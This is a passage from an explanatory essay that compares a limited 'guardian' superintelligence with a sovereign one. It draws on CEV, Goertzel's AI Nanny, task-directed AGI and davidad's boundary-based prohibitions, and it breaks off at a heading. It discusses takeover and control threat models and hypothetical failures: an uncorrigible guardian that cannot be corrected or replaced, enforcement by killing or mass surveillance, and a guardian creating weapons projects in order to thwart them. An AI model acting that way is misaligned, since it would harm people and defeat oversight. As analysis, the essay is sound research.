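# Whether a limited guardian is easier to align than a full sovereign superintelligence

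## The two designs and what "easier to align" can mean

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, and to align one is to get it to pursue what people want it to pursue. People have proposed very different jobs for such a system. One proposal is a guardian, a superintelligence with power over the whole world that enforces a few rules, such as a ban on catastrophic weapons, and otherwise leaves people alone. Another is a sovereign, which acts on its own judgement, without waiting for orders, to bring about what is good for people over the long term. Supporters of the guardian think it is easier to align because its makers don't have to tell it what a good life or a good society is. Critics answer that a system able to police the world would have to understand and respect nearly everything people care about before anyone could safely switch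 it on, so limiting it to a few rules doesn't make it easier to align. Some of them think the guardian is harder to align than the sovereign.

Newspapers covered the question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting any surrender of free will and, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task. A guardian falls between the two because it governs only a few matters.

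### Sovereigns, genies and the guardian between them

The term "sovereign" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contrasts it with "genie". Katja Grace (2014) summarises the distinction in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. This definition does not require great power or good intentions. Grace remarks that an AI that held an office job on its own initiative would also be a sovereign. The dispute about guardians concerns a narrower kind, the superintelligent sovereign whose objective is people's long-term good.

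The best-known candidate for that objective is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). CEV is what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. The system would act where these wishes agree, and could use them to rewrite or replace its own goal.

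By Bostrom's definition, a guardian is a sovereign because it doesn't wait for orders, but its goal is narrow, like an order to a genie. A genie's narrow order is reassuring largely because it comes to an end. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the genie's tasks as ones that can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The job of preventing a weapon is never complete. The guardian has to keep acting everywhere for as long as anyone might break the rule, and it has to be strong enough to stop the most capable rival that people could build.

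Something like a guardian appears early in this literature, in the Sysop Scenario of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), where a superintelligence serves as a single underlying operating system for the solar system. People could live in communities as different as they liked, and the system would step in if someone tried, for example, to create another sentient being in order to abuse it. Yudkowsky argued for one such system rather than many independent ones because, even if most new superintelligences were good, an aggressor would eventually appear and consume everyone whom an existing superintelligence did not protect. He added that perfect defences would not help either, because a tyrant could torture his subjects behind them and nobody could intervene.

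From outside, the Sysop would look much like a guardian. But instead of writing down its rules, Yudkowsky proposed to build a Friendly AI and let it work out whether a Sysop was a good idea. "Friendly AI" is his name for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. In the CEV essay, he likewise suggests that humanity's extrapolated wishes should settle on a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand, instead of optimising every detail of individual lives, but he advises against writing this suggestion into the initial design. So a sovereign might end up behaving exactly as a guardian does. The difference is that a guardian's builders fix its rules in advance, whereas a sovereign arrives at its rules by reasoning and can drop them if the reasons fail.

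A guardian might, for example, have a single rule: nobody may build another superintelligence or a weapon of mass destruction, and nothing else may be disturbed. The second half restrains the guardian itself. Without it, the guardian could enforce the ban by killing everyone, since that is the surest way to stop people from building something. But the restraint cannot be absolute, because a guardian that disturbed nothing could not inspect a laboratory or seize a reactor. It has to mean something like "nothing beyond what enforcement requires", and the rule does not specify how much enforcement requires.

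### The complexity and fragility of value

The main reason to settle for a guardian, even though a sovereign promises much more, is the thesis that human values are complex and fragile. Values are complex if a full statement of them would be very long, and fragile if a statement with one part missing could be worth almost nothing.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that human values are complex, using a thought experiment. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe until the end of time. (It is not a genie in Bostrom's sense, because it takes only one instruction.) It follows its instructions literally and can find methods that no human would expect. If the principle is to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest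 possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience. If the principle is to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If the principle is to satisfy human desires, it has to deal with desires that are inconsistent and often conflict between people, so it may find it easier to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground. Each of these theories has had serious philosophical defenders, and each leaves out something that nearly everybody wants. The examples show that several short statements of human values fail, but not how long an adequate one would be.

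Yudkowsky's essay on CEV puts the same thought in a formula. Suppose that a function U measures how good a state of the world x is for people, and that it is a sum with one term for each human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is only for illustration, and Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology does not run on such functions. If programmers write ten commandments for an AI, and these work as well as anyone could hope, the AI acquires only rough copies V₁ to V₁₀ of the first ten terms and lacks the other 235. An AI that maximises the sum of the copies will give up any amount of the missing terms for a slight gain in the ten it has. If safety is among the ten and liberty is not, it will take away people's liberty to keep them from harm.

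Fragility is a further claim about how much is lost through such an omission. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all of human value but without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another imagined mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or found a lover, but does not care whether the discovery or the lover exists. Yudkowsky holds that more than one omission would be fatal by itself, though not every omission would be. He supports this with thought experiments about minds that push their goals as far as physics allows, and refers the reader to about three quarters of his earlier posts for the full defence.

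If the thesis is right, a sovereign with a nearly correct goal could be a disaster, which makes a short list of rules look attractive. The guardian does not try to produce a good future, so it can leave the terms from U₁₁ onwards, such as boredom, to the people who already have them. If the list omits a prohibition, the guardian fails to prevent whatever that prohibition would have covered, and the resulting harm may be great but need not be total. Yudkowsky also observes in the CEV essay that ruling out a few narrow bad futures takes less influence and less consensus than steering humanity into one narrow good one. However, he was writing about how a sovereign should use its power, and he withdrew the point as a fixed design rule before he had finished the essay.

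All this depends on the guardian leaving everything else alone, and here the arguments for complexity count against it too. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that rules can conflict, that they don't cover every situation, and that even a single rule can conflict with itself, as when every option, including inaction, harms someone. A one-rule guardian could easily face this problem. Suppose a company is a week away from building a superintelligence, and its computers also run a city's hospitals. Shutting the computers down would disrupt much of what the rule protects, but leaving them on would break the ban. To choose well, the guardian needs some idea of how much hospitals matter to people, which is the kind of knowledge its makers hoped it wouldn't need.

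### Five senses of "easier"

Someone who calls a guardian easier to align may mean that its goal is easier to specify, instil, or keep stable, that a mistake in the goal is easier to survive, or that it is easier to check that the system achieved the goal. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Specifying a goal means saying, in rules, examples or a procedure, what the system should aim at. The guardian looks strongest here, but its advantage is smaller than it seems. Its goal fits in one sentence, and so does CEV, which avoids having to spell out all of ethics by describing a procedure for finding out what people value. Neither sentence is nearly precise enough to build from, so the comparison depends on how much work it takes to make each one precise. For the guardian, most of that work is defining "disturbed".

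Instilling a goal means making the system actually pursue what its makers specified. Yudkowsky's example of failure is an AI that is trained to make humans smile and then covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Even a short goal can fail in this way. A guardian trained on thousands of examples of thwarted weapons projects might come to value thwarting them, and cause new projects to be started so that it can thwart those too.

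A goal is stable if it stays the same while the system learns and rewrites itself. For a guardian, the words that define the goal must also keep a clear meaning over a very long time. For example, people might gradually enhance their own minds until they are as capable as the guardian, and its makers may never have considered whether that counts as building another superintelligence.

How much easier a guardian is to align depends on where the difficulty of alignment lies, and Yudkowsky has given more than one answer. In 2004 he ranked three parts of the problem. Keeping a goal constant through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, choosing a good goal was harder, and designing a framework in which the chosen goal does not wipe out the species was the hard part. The choice between a guardian and a sovereign mainly affects the second part. Later, in the discussion beneath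 the Arbital entry, he thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build than a cautious genie that takes short-term orders and tries to change little. But he gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty lies in stability and in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, in which case building a sovereign instead might add only one per cent to the difficulty. He was comparing a sovereign with a genie, and a guardian lacks some of the genie's advantages, but a guardian's shorter goal likewise helps only with the parts of the problem that depend on what the goal is.

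The two designs are hard to check for different reasons. Grace doubts that asking a sovereign to describe its intended future before it acts would catch a subtle error, because the future is too large to describe in a conversation and a system that is wrong about people's values cannot identify which details to point out. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer yes or no, but he expected even a good future to horrify a present-day judge, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800. With the one-rule guardian, people can at least ask whether a second superintelligence or a forbidden weapon exists. It is much harder to tell whether the guardian has disturbed anything else, since that means comparing the world with one in which nobody had switched it on.

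The guardian's simplicity can also make mistakes harder to fix. Suppose the builders of the one-rule guardian find, after launch, that they defined weapons of mass destruction so broadly that the guardian closes vaccine factories. They could not replace it with a corrected version, because that would be another superintelligence, which the rule forbids anyone to build. The error is permanent unless the builders also gave the guardian corrigibility, a disposition to let the people responsible correct it or shut it down, which the rule does not mention. CEV is far harder to specify, but it treats revision as part of the goal. Yudkowsky wrote: "If we scream, the rules change." Even this works only if the first version of the procedure is good enough to recognize such an objection, because any revision has to go through it.

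## The view that a guardian is easier

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

One way to keep a guardian's mistakes from lasting forever is to give it a fixed term. In the most explicit early proposal for a guardian, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a machine that would protect humanity from its own technology for about two hundred years and then give up power. In the meantime, people would work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the runaway change he expected once machines far surpassed human intelligence. He called the idea "odious", but he thought the same of government, which he also considered necessary.

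The nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a huge force of robots, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve a set of preprogrammed goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing these goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
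- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, housing and computers
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand
- a mandate to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

This machine is less limited than the word "nanny" suggests. Ending disease and scarcity means improving people's lives, which is a sovereign's work, and it involves judgements such as whether a ninety-year-old who refuses treatment is dying voluntarily. The ban on technologies covers anything that gets in the way of the other goals, so it expands with the rest of the list. For example, the nanny might have reason to forbid strong encryption because it would keep the surveillance system from reading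 messages. To respect the majority, the nanny would have to work out what billions of people would think if they were better informed. CEV depends on a similar but far more ambitious counterfactual. Goertzel's list is therefore much harder to specify than a single rule against rival superintelligences.

Goertzel also wavered on how long the nanny should last. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) considers both a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever and one that only delays it.

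His argument for building it has five premises. Halting technology is not feasible. Individuals and small groups can do ever more damage with ever less intelligence and money. Humans are becoming less able to monitor dangerous projects and stop them. Building a nanny is a much easier technical problem than building an AI that would reliably launch a good Singularity. Restraining new technology permanently, or for a very long time, is undesirable. The argument depends most on the claim that the nanny is much easier to build, since the other premises show only that humanity needs protection for a while. If the two machines were equally hard to build, anyone able to build the nanny could build the better one instead. In setting out the argument, Goertzel supports the claim only by saying that it "seems commonsensical" given current science and engineering.

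He gave more of a reason in his replies to objectors. One objector said that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly, which he found "wholly implausible". Keeping goals fixed while a mind radically rewrites itself raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, he wrote, and nobody can remove the uncertainty in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself. The nanny avoids both difficulties because it is only moderately superhuman and does not remake itself. This argument is about keeping a goal stable, and the advantage comes from the cap on the nanny's intelligence, so a sovereign with the same cap would share it, whatever its goal.

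Goertzel thought that the difficulty of turning a slightly superhuman AI into a nanny would depend on how it was built. He expected little trouble with systems that have explicitly written goals, such as his own project OpenCog. He conceded that the problem might be more serious with a system that closely copied the human brain and whose designers only weakly understood its workings. The leading AI systems of 2026 are much closer to this second case, because they are trained neural networks and their developers have no list of goals inside them to edit.

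He answered the objection that nobody could state the nanny's goals precisely by calling this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He relied on the nanny's mandate to listen to suggestions, but admitted that it might misread that mandate too and then stubbornly keep misreading everything else. He advised people to get a feel for the system before giving it much power, and said the plan should be judged against the alternatives. When asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, he replied, "Oops." Later critics argued that the nanny's makers would have to solve all of Friendly AI anyway.

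### What a guardian keeps of the case for limited tasks

Yudkowsky argues for aiming lower, at a task-directed AI that carries out an order and stops. Arbital gives four reasons why such an AI might be easier to build safely than a sovereign. It can ask its users what they mean, both before and during the work. Its makers can limit its power to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks also have an end, and a single task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, may be simpler to explain than everything people value. Yudkowsky hoped these advantages might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

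He thought a sovereign was probably much harder to build because he suspected that a machine could learn to avoid unnecessary side effects, and to report the large ones it expected, without being able to predict what people would count as harm. In his example, a machine makes a burrito safely without knowing what people would think about the long-term influence of AI-made burritos on society. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that this was the easier problem.

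A guardian lacks the advantage of a task that ends, because more effort can always make it slightly more certain that nobody is building a rival superintelligence. A guardian that wanted to be as certain as possible would end up searching every home. Its makers could tell it to stop increasing its efforts once the risk for the coming year is below, say, one in a thousand, but the risk would still accumulate. At that limit, the chance of at least one rival over Goertzel's two hundred years would be about 18 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Keeping the total below one per cent would mean holding the yearly risk to about one in 20,000, which would require far more intrusive policing.

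A guardian keeps only part of the benefit of limited power. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI* (2017), explains that this benefit comes from never running a dangerous search, which is safer than running it and trying to ensure the answer is harmless. He also gives two obstacles to limiting an AI. Because more power and intelligence help with almost any goal, designers would have to suppress the pursuit of them throughout the system. And a general intelligence has no separate module for each subject that designers could turn down. A guardian faces both obstacles and must also be strong enough to beat any rival. If its ban works, however, rivals stay weak, and the guardian's intelligence can stay at a fixed level. Goertzel relied on this when he compared the nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But a cap on intelligence does not limit the guardian's reach, which has to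 cover the planet.

A guardian can also ask questions, though it is less clear whom it should ask. Suppose it finds a hidden laboratory a week away from completing a forbidden system. It can't sensibly ask the laboratory's staff for permission to intervene, so its makers would have to appoint a group to answer, and that group would then have a say over the use of force everywhere on Earth. Arbital describes the temptation that comes with this kind of power as the obvious disadvantage of task-directed AI. With a sovereign, the temptation arises mainly during development, but people who give orders to a powerful machine face it for as long as they use it. A guardian could be designed to consult nobody, which would remove the temptation but also the chance for people to catch its misunderstandings.

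The remaining advantage is the simpler goal, which guardian supporters care about most. A rule against rival superintelligences covers less than the whole of human value, but a guardian has large effects whenever it does its job, whereas the burrito machine can keep nearly all its effects inside a kitchen. A guardian closes companies, seizes computers and watches people against their will. Telling it to have few effects is therefore not enough. It must also distinguish acceptable large effects from unacceptable ones, a judgment that users make themselves with Yudkowsky's machine.

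His wider design rule also supports the guardian only in part. According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, the first AI with advanced general intelligence should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later ones from destroying the world six months afterwards. A plan's danger depends on the kind of thinking it requires, not on how alarming its physical actions look. Searching for strategies across every field of knowledge, for instance, is dangerous, so the AI should do it rarely, where the programmers can see it and only with their permission. By this standard, a guardian is safer than a sovereign, which has to reason about the whole of human good into the distant future, but less safe than an AI limited to a single task. People who want to evade a ban can choose the field in which they do it, whether chip design, biology or contract law, so the guardian has to search all of them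 continually. It also has to anticipate what people intend, whereas one of the safer designs that Arbital proposes barely models human minds.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, moved from planning a sovereign to planning an AI for limited tasks, without adopting a guardian in between. Around 2013 it planned to build a world-altering Friendly AI. Wei Dai, who had argued against that plan, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that MIRI gave it up mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment is. By its 2017 strategy update, MIRI (2017) thought the most plausible route to a good outcome was an AI with the minimum abilities needed to end the immediate danger. That AI would carry out limited tasks, and humanity would settle the long-run questions later. In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy again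 and began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Under such an agreement, governments would do much of what people want a guardian for. This history shows how difficult some of the earliest advocates of a sovereign came to think building one was. It provides little evidence about guardians, because MIRI replaced the sovereign with an AI whose work would end once its tasks were done.

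### The size of the target

Another argument for the guardian is that many possible futures avoid catastrophe but few come close to the best humanity could achieve, so builders who want only to avoid catastrophe have a much larger target. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is a related, more specific conjecture that avoiding a short, understandable list of things is enough for existential safety.

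The most careful argument that the best futures are a small target is *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), which Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for the research organisation Forethought. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5, so someone should prefer it to a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

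Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely in many different cultures, at peace and in a restored natural world. They argue that this future could miss most of the value that was possible, even though most people would call it mostly great. Its people might mistreat digital minds, act on a mistaken theory of wellbeing, or stay on a few planets when they could have filled galaxies with good lives. Nobody would notice the loss, because everyone might be content.

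A toy model shows how such losses could combine. Let the value of the future be a product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each factor averages one half, but V averages only 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent is worth about 0.48. The same model also gives the chance of hitting each target. The chance that none of the five factors falls below 0.1 is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The chance that all five are above 0.9 is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

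James Brobin objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* that a product of positive factors can never be negative, so the model omits futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. People could bring about such a future without building any forbidden weapon or rival AI. If the safe target also excludes these futures, it is smaller than it first appears, and the guardian needs more rules.

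Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral theories would make the target large. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one part in twenty billion of the possible value, because about twenty billion galaxies are within reach. If value instead has a ceiling, and good and bad things count separately, a civilisation that filled every reachable star system could fall short of a mostly great future by putting one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use. The target is large only on a narrow set of theories, on which there is a low ceiling to the difference humanity can make and good things can cancel out bad ones. They think those theories have serious problems of their own.

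Even if good futures are as rare as they estimate, that would not show that a guardian is easier to align. Their estimate assumes that nobody is making a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best future. Rarity matters a great deal to a society that drifts, but much less when a superintelligence is steering. A sovereign with the right goal could reach a good future even if very few futures are good. Having many acceptable futures would not guarantee safety either, because a guardian with a badly worded rule could still steer the world away from all of them. The builders need to know how many of the goals they might actually end up giving the machine would lead to an acceptable future, which the toy model does not address.

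The same essay also makes a guardian look like a large sacrifice of future value. If people living under a guardian could expect a future worth 0.03, on this scale they would do better with a sovereign that had a 4 per cent chance of producing the best feasible future and otherwise killed everyone. Few people would accept that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that a theory that makes value proportional to resources can seem fanatical. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against treating a low score as a bleak future, since a world that achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible could still be wildly better than the present one.

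Two critics of Forethought's approach come closer to arguing for a guardian. One, in that thread, compares society to a ship and would rather improve the ship, so that it keeps moving into better waters, than steer for a small island it will probably miss. Another, commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, thinks questions about the best future can wait, because if well-intentioned people control an AI that does what they intend, humanity can reflect at length before answering them. A guardian would protect that period of reflection without needing the answers in advance.

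But some questions can't be postponed. Forethought points out that the first settlers of other star systems may capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available, and that any rule governing this will be catastrophic according to some reasonable moral views. If a guardian doesn't intervene, whoever launches first may take most of the universe.

### Doing without people's final values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason to think a superintelligence could be safe without a complete account of human values. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), he counts the problem as solved if people avoid a bad AI takeover, build superintelligent agents, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and get a significant part of those benefits from the agents themselves. He doubts that this requires an AI that cares about people's "values on reflection",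 meaning what they would want after some ideal process of thought, as in CEV. He also suspects that these values may not be well defined, which would be a serious problem for a sovereign built to pursue them.

He takes up an old example in which someone asks a powerful machine to get a grandmother out of a fire, and it kills her in the process. To judge whether that would be all right with her grandson Bob, a rescuer only needs to know what the actual Bob would say, not what a vastly more intelligent Bob would say. People treat one another decently every day by following shared norms and avoiding what the other person would plainly object to, even though hardly anyone knows where anyone else's values would lead on reflection. Some cases are unclear, such as what counts as manipulation, but the main fear about AI is that it will do something flagrantly bad, such as killing everyone.

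For harder questions, Carlsmith suggests an "honest oracle", an AI that answers truthfully to the best of its ability. Before letting another system carry out a plan to cure cancer, people could ask the oracle whether the plan would lead to anything they would immediately regret, or what ten copies of themselves would conclude after debating it. He thinks the answers to all such questions are roughly all that "values on reflection" could amount to. He acknowledges that an honest oracle might be dangerous or extremely difficult to build, but he expects that a good enough concept of honesty is simpler than the full detail of what people would value.

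If Carlsmith is right, a guardian's makers can leave out a great deal. Its rules concern flagrant acts, such as releasing a plague, and ordinary people can judge whether a proposed way of stopping such acts is tolerable. But his argument assumes that people stay in control and can refuse permission, and the benefits he wants do not include handing civilisation over to trusted superintelligences. A guardian exists partly to overrule people. If Bob is building the forbidden machine, the guardian cannot decide whether to stop him by asking what he would say, so it needs another standard for whose objections count and how much force it may use. Ordinary norms of policing supply much of that standard, and police officers apply them without a theory of anyone's final values. But those norms developed for police whom courts can overrule and governments can dismiss, and a guardian might answer to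 neither.

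## The conjecture that a short list of prohibitions is enough

If no court can overrule a guardian and no government can dismiss it, its goal has to include limits on its conduct. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) conjectured that a list of things to avoid could set those limits without requiring much knowledge of human values. He called this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" refers to what duty requires or forbids.

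He wanted a way to end the "acute risk period", the years in which somebody might build an AI that kills everyone, without creating a worse danger. In his plan, people and AI systems would first write a scientific model of the world that people could understand. An AI would use the model to search for a course of action, and a proof-checking program would confirm that this course prevented a list of bad outcomes, even on pessimistic assumptions about where the model might be wrong. The system would run for a fixed term, perhaps decades, while people worked on a more ambitious kind of alignment. The hypothesis concerns the list of bad outcomes.

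### The hypothesis and its parts

Dalrymple conjectured that there is a set of features f₁, …, fₙ of possible histories of the world over a finite period, such that:

- each feature is either zero or negative
- people can understand the features
- people can be reasonably confident that, if all the features are near zero, existential safety is very likely (humanity survives and keeps its long-term prospects)
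- technology within reach of existing science could, with high probability, bring all of them to zero

Zero means that the bad thing does not happen, and lower values mean more of it. Because no feature can rise above zero, a history doesn't score higher for being happy or beautiful. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI with ten commandments, a machine with Dalrymple's features has nothing more to gain once they all reach zero. Some positive goals fit the same form. If people need W litres of clean water and get w, the feature min(0, w − W) is negative in a shortage and zero whenever there is enough. The makers must accept "near zero", though, because a machine that tried to make exact zero as probable as possible would again search every home.

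Dalrymple compared the list to a limit on noise. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert will not damage anyone's hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. He expected to find a property Q of histories that lies between two extremes:

all the principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ nobody kills everyone

Q requires more than bare survival and far less than everything an idealised humanity would want. He thought the gap between the two was vast, leaving plenty of room for a Q that people could write down.

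Each part of the hypothesis can fail while the others hold. People could understand and keep to a list that forbids only nuclear explosions and engineered plagues, but it isn't sufficient, because a machine could cover all the farmland with solar panels and starve everyone without breaking it. A rule that no molecule may enter anyone's body without that person's agreement would stop every poison and is easy to understand, but it isn't feasible, because people breathe one another's air. If the features are millions of numbers inside a neural network trained to recognise safe histories, they might forbid exactly the right things, but people couldn't understand them well enough to tell. A list of the right things can also fail if the scoring stops too soon. A machine with a thirty-year term could keep every feature at zero while draining the groundwater that people will need in the fortieth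 year.

Dalrymple expected that if his plan rested on a mistake, people would discover it before they switched anything on, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible if the mistake is about feasibility, because the search would find no acceptable course of action. But no test would reveal that the list was insufficient, because the proof-checker can only compare plans with the list. People would have to notice the missing prohibition themselves.

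### Boundaries and Markov blankets

Dalrymple drew the content of the list from an idea by the researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch argued that game theory and bargaining theory lack the concept of a boundary, such as a cell's membrane or a country's border. A person's boundary includes the skin and the senses. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. This makes them attractive for a guardian, which could leave a bacterium's membrane intact without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium wants. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024, Dalrymple agreed that he mainly meant the boundaries around humans, and to some degree those around animals, plants, nations and institutions.

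To define a boundary mathematically, Critch uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two parts of a system. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* builds one from three things that change over time: the inside of a person (H), the boundary (B) and the environment (E). The environment affects the boundary, which affects the inside. A lamp, for example, acts on the eye, which acts on the brain. The inside also affects the environment through the boundary, when the person speaks or moves. In this model, E and H never affect each other directly.

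A violation is an influence that gets into the person without passing through B, which Critch calls infiltration. He measures it by mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. In simplified form:

infiltration = I(Hₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Hₜ, Bₜ)

Infiltration is how much the environment's present state tells an observer about the person's inside a moment later, if the observer already knows the present state of the inside and the boundary. With a perfect blanket, it is zero. Suppose a machine flips a fair coin and, depending on the result, plants one of two beliefs directly in someone's brain. An observer who knows the state of the brain and senses beforehand still needs the coin's result to predict the belief, so the infiltration is one bit. Real people always leak a little, since viruses get in and the brain's electrical activity spreads out.

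Dalrymple's own definition, which he gave in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, compares two models of a person. One allows influence only through the boundary, and the other allows it to go anywhere. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have without the action. If predictions are scored logarithmically and each model is the best of its kind, the average gap between their scores is exactly the infiltration in the formula. Because the definition considers what would have happened without the action, similar actions can count differently. Dalrymple wrote that enclosing someone's house in concrete probably pierces a boundary, because people can normally walk out to the street, but that adding more concrete around someone who is already a prisoner does not.

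Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubted that a Markov blanket could describe an agent that moves. When a grasshopper jumps, different points in space separate it from its surroundings. Defenders answered that statistical independence defines a blanket, so it doesn't have to be a fixed set of places, and Demski later withdrew the criticism. Nobody has yet shown how a machine would find the blankets of eight billion people in real data.

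### Violence, pandemics and cancer

Dalrymple used boundaries to explain how little ethics the system would need. He said the system could work to prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably could not prevent deaths from cancer. A bullet or a virus crosses a person's boundary from outside. A tumour grows from the patient's own cells, so it crosses no boundary, but a guardian that removed it would. Letting the patient die would not be a violation, because withholding a cure does not cross anyone's boundary on Dalrymple's definition.

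This would save the guardian's makers work. Unlike Goertzel's nanny, a guardian of boundaries could let patients and their doctors decide whether to treat an illness.

But the line is less clear than the examples suggest. Asbestos and some viruses cause cancer, and both come from outside the body. The usual ways to stop a pandemic are vaccination, which puts a needle through the skin, and quarantine, which confines people much as the concrete does. A guardian with advanced enough technology might avoid both by filtering the air or destroying the virus before it reached anyone. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised another problem. A virus generally doesn't break into a cell. The cell lets it in, as it lets in nutrients, and it is hard to say why only the virus's entry is a violation without mentioning what the cell needs or prefers.

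Surgery raises the same problem for people. In Dalrymple's example, a patient agrees to have a tumour cut out, and an overzealous protector of boundaries stops the surgeon. He hoped that what Critch calls boundary protocols would allow crossings that both sides accept, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics. Such a protocol must define consent and specify who may give it for a small child or an unconscious patient. A commenter on the dialogue added harder cases, such as when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own and whether euthanasia always violates one. People disagree about these, so somebody would have to choose. An idealised humanity would surely endorse emergency surgery on unconscious people, so its principles do not imply a flat ban on crossing boundaries. For Dalrymple's chain of implications to hold, Q has to contain the exceptions from the start.

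### What happens to the one-rule guardian

This scheme offers the one-rule guardian a definition of "disturbed". One feature would score rival superintelligences, another would score weapons of mass destruction, and the rest would score crossings of people's boundaries. The guardian could then do anything that left everyone's boundary intact.

Suppose the guardian finds the hidden laboratory a week before the forbidden system is ready. If the staff give up when the guardian cuts their electricity, every feature stays at zero. But if they keep restarting in new buildings, the guardian may have to confine them, which crosses a boundary. If confinement is necessary, no course of action keeps every feature at zero, so feasibility fails in the situation for which people would want a guardian. Dalrymple thought a watchman should defend even the boundaries of aggressors. Such a watchman would therefore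 have to act on machines and leave people alone, perhaps by disabling every advanced chip in the world.

That works only if the boundaries exclude property. If they do, the guardian can also close vaccine factories or switch off a hospital's computers without crossing a boundary. Dalrymple accepts a similar result for food, saying that destroying all of someone's food sources without touching the person is "almost surely not" a piercing. He therefore adds things the system must provide. *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) mentions a handful of limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and elsewhere he adds food and a breathable atmosphere. In the 2022 proposal he also wanted everyone to have enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. With these additions the list is still short, but it includes duties as well as prohibitions, and it would need another entry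 to cover the hospital's computers.

The makers must also decide whether the guardian should avoid committing violations or minimise the number that occur. Suppose it can stop a rival machine from killing five people only by killing a guard. A guardian that minimises violations would kill the guard, while one that only avoids committing them would let the five die, and by the same rule could let the rival kill everyone. In August 2022 Dalrymple described a "night watchman" scored by how its worst-treated citizen fares. If it counts all deaths as equally bad, this watchman is indifferent between one death and five, because somebody dies either way.

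Dalrymple's 2022 proposal changes the rule over time. While the system builds infrastructure across the planet, only the effects of its own actions would count, much as in an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world. After that, everyone's violations would count. The initial exemption is sensible because people are already killing one another, and the system could not bring that to zero at once. But a guardian that later has to keep all violence near zero has a strong reason to watch everybody. The blanket formula does not penalise surveillance, because it counts only influences that go into a person, and surveillance takes information out. The guardian's makers could add a feature for privacy, but that might prevent it from ever finding a dangerous laboratory.

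### What a finite list leaves out

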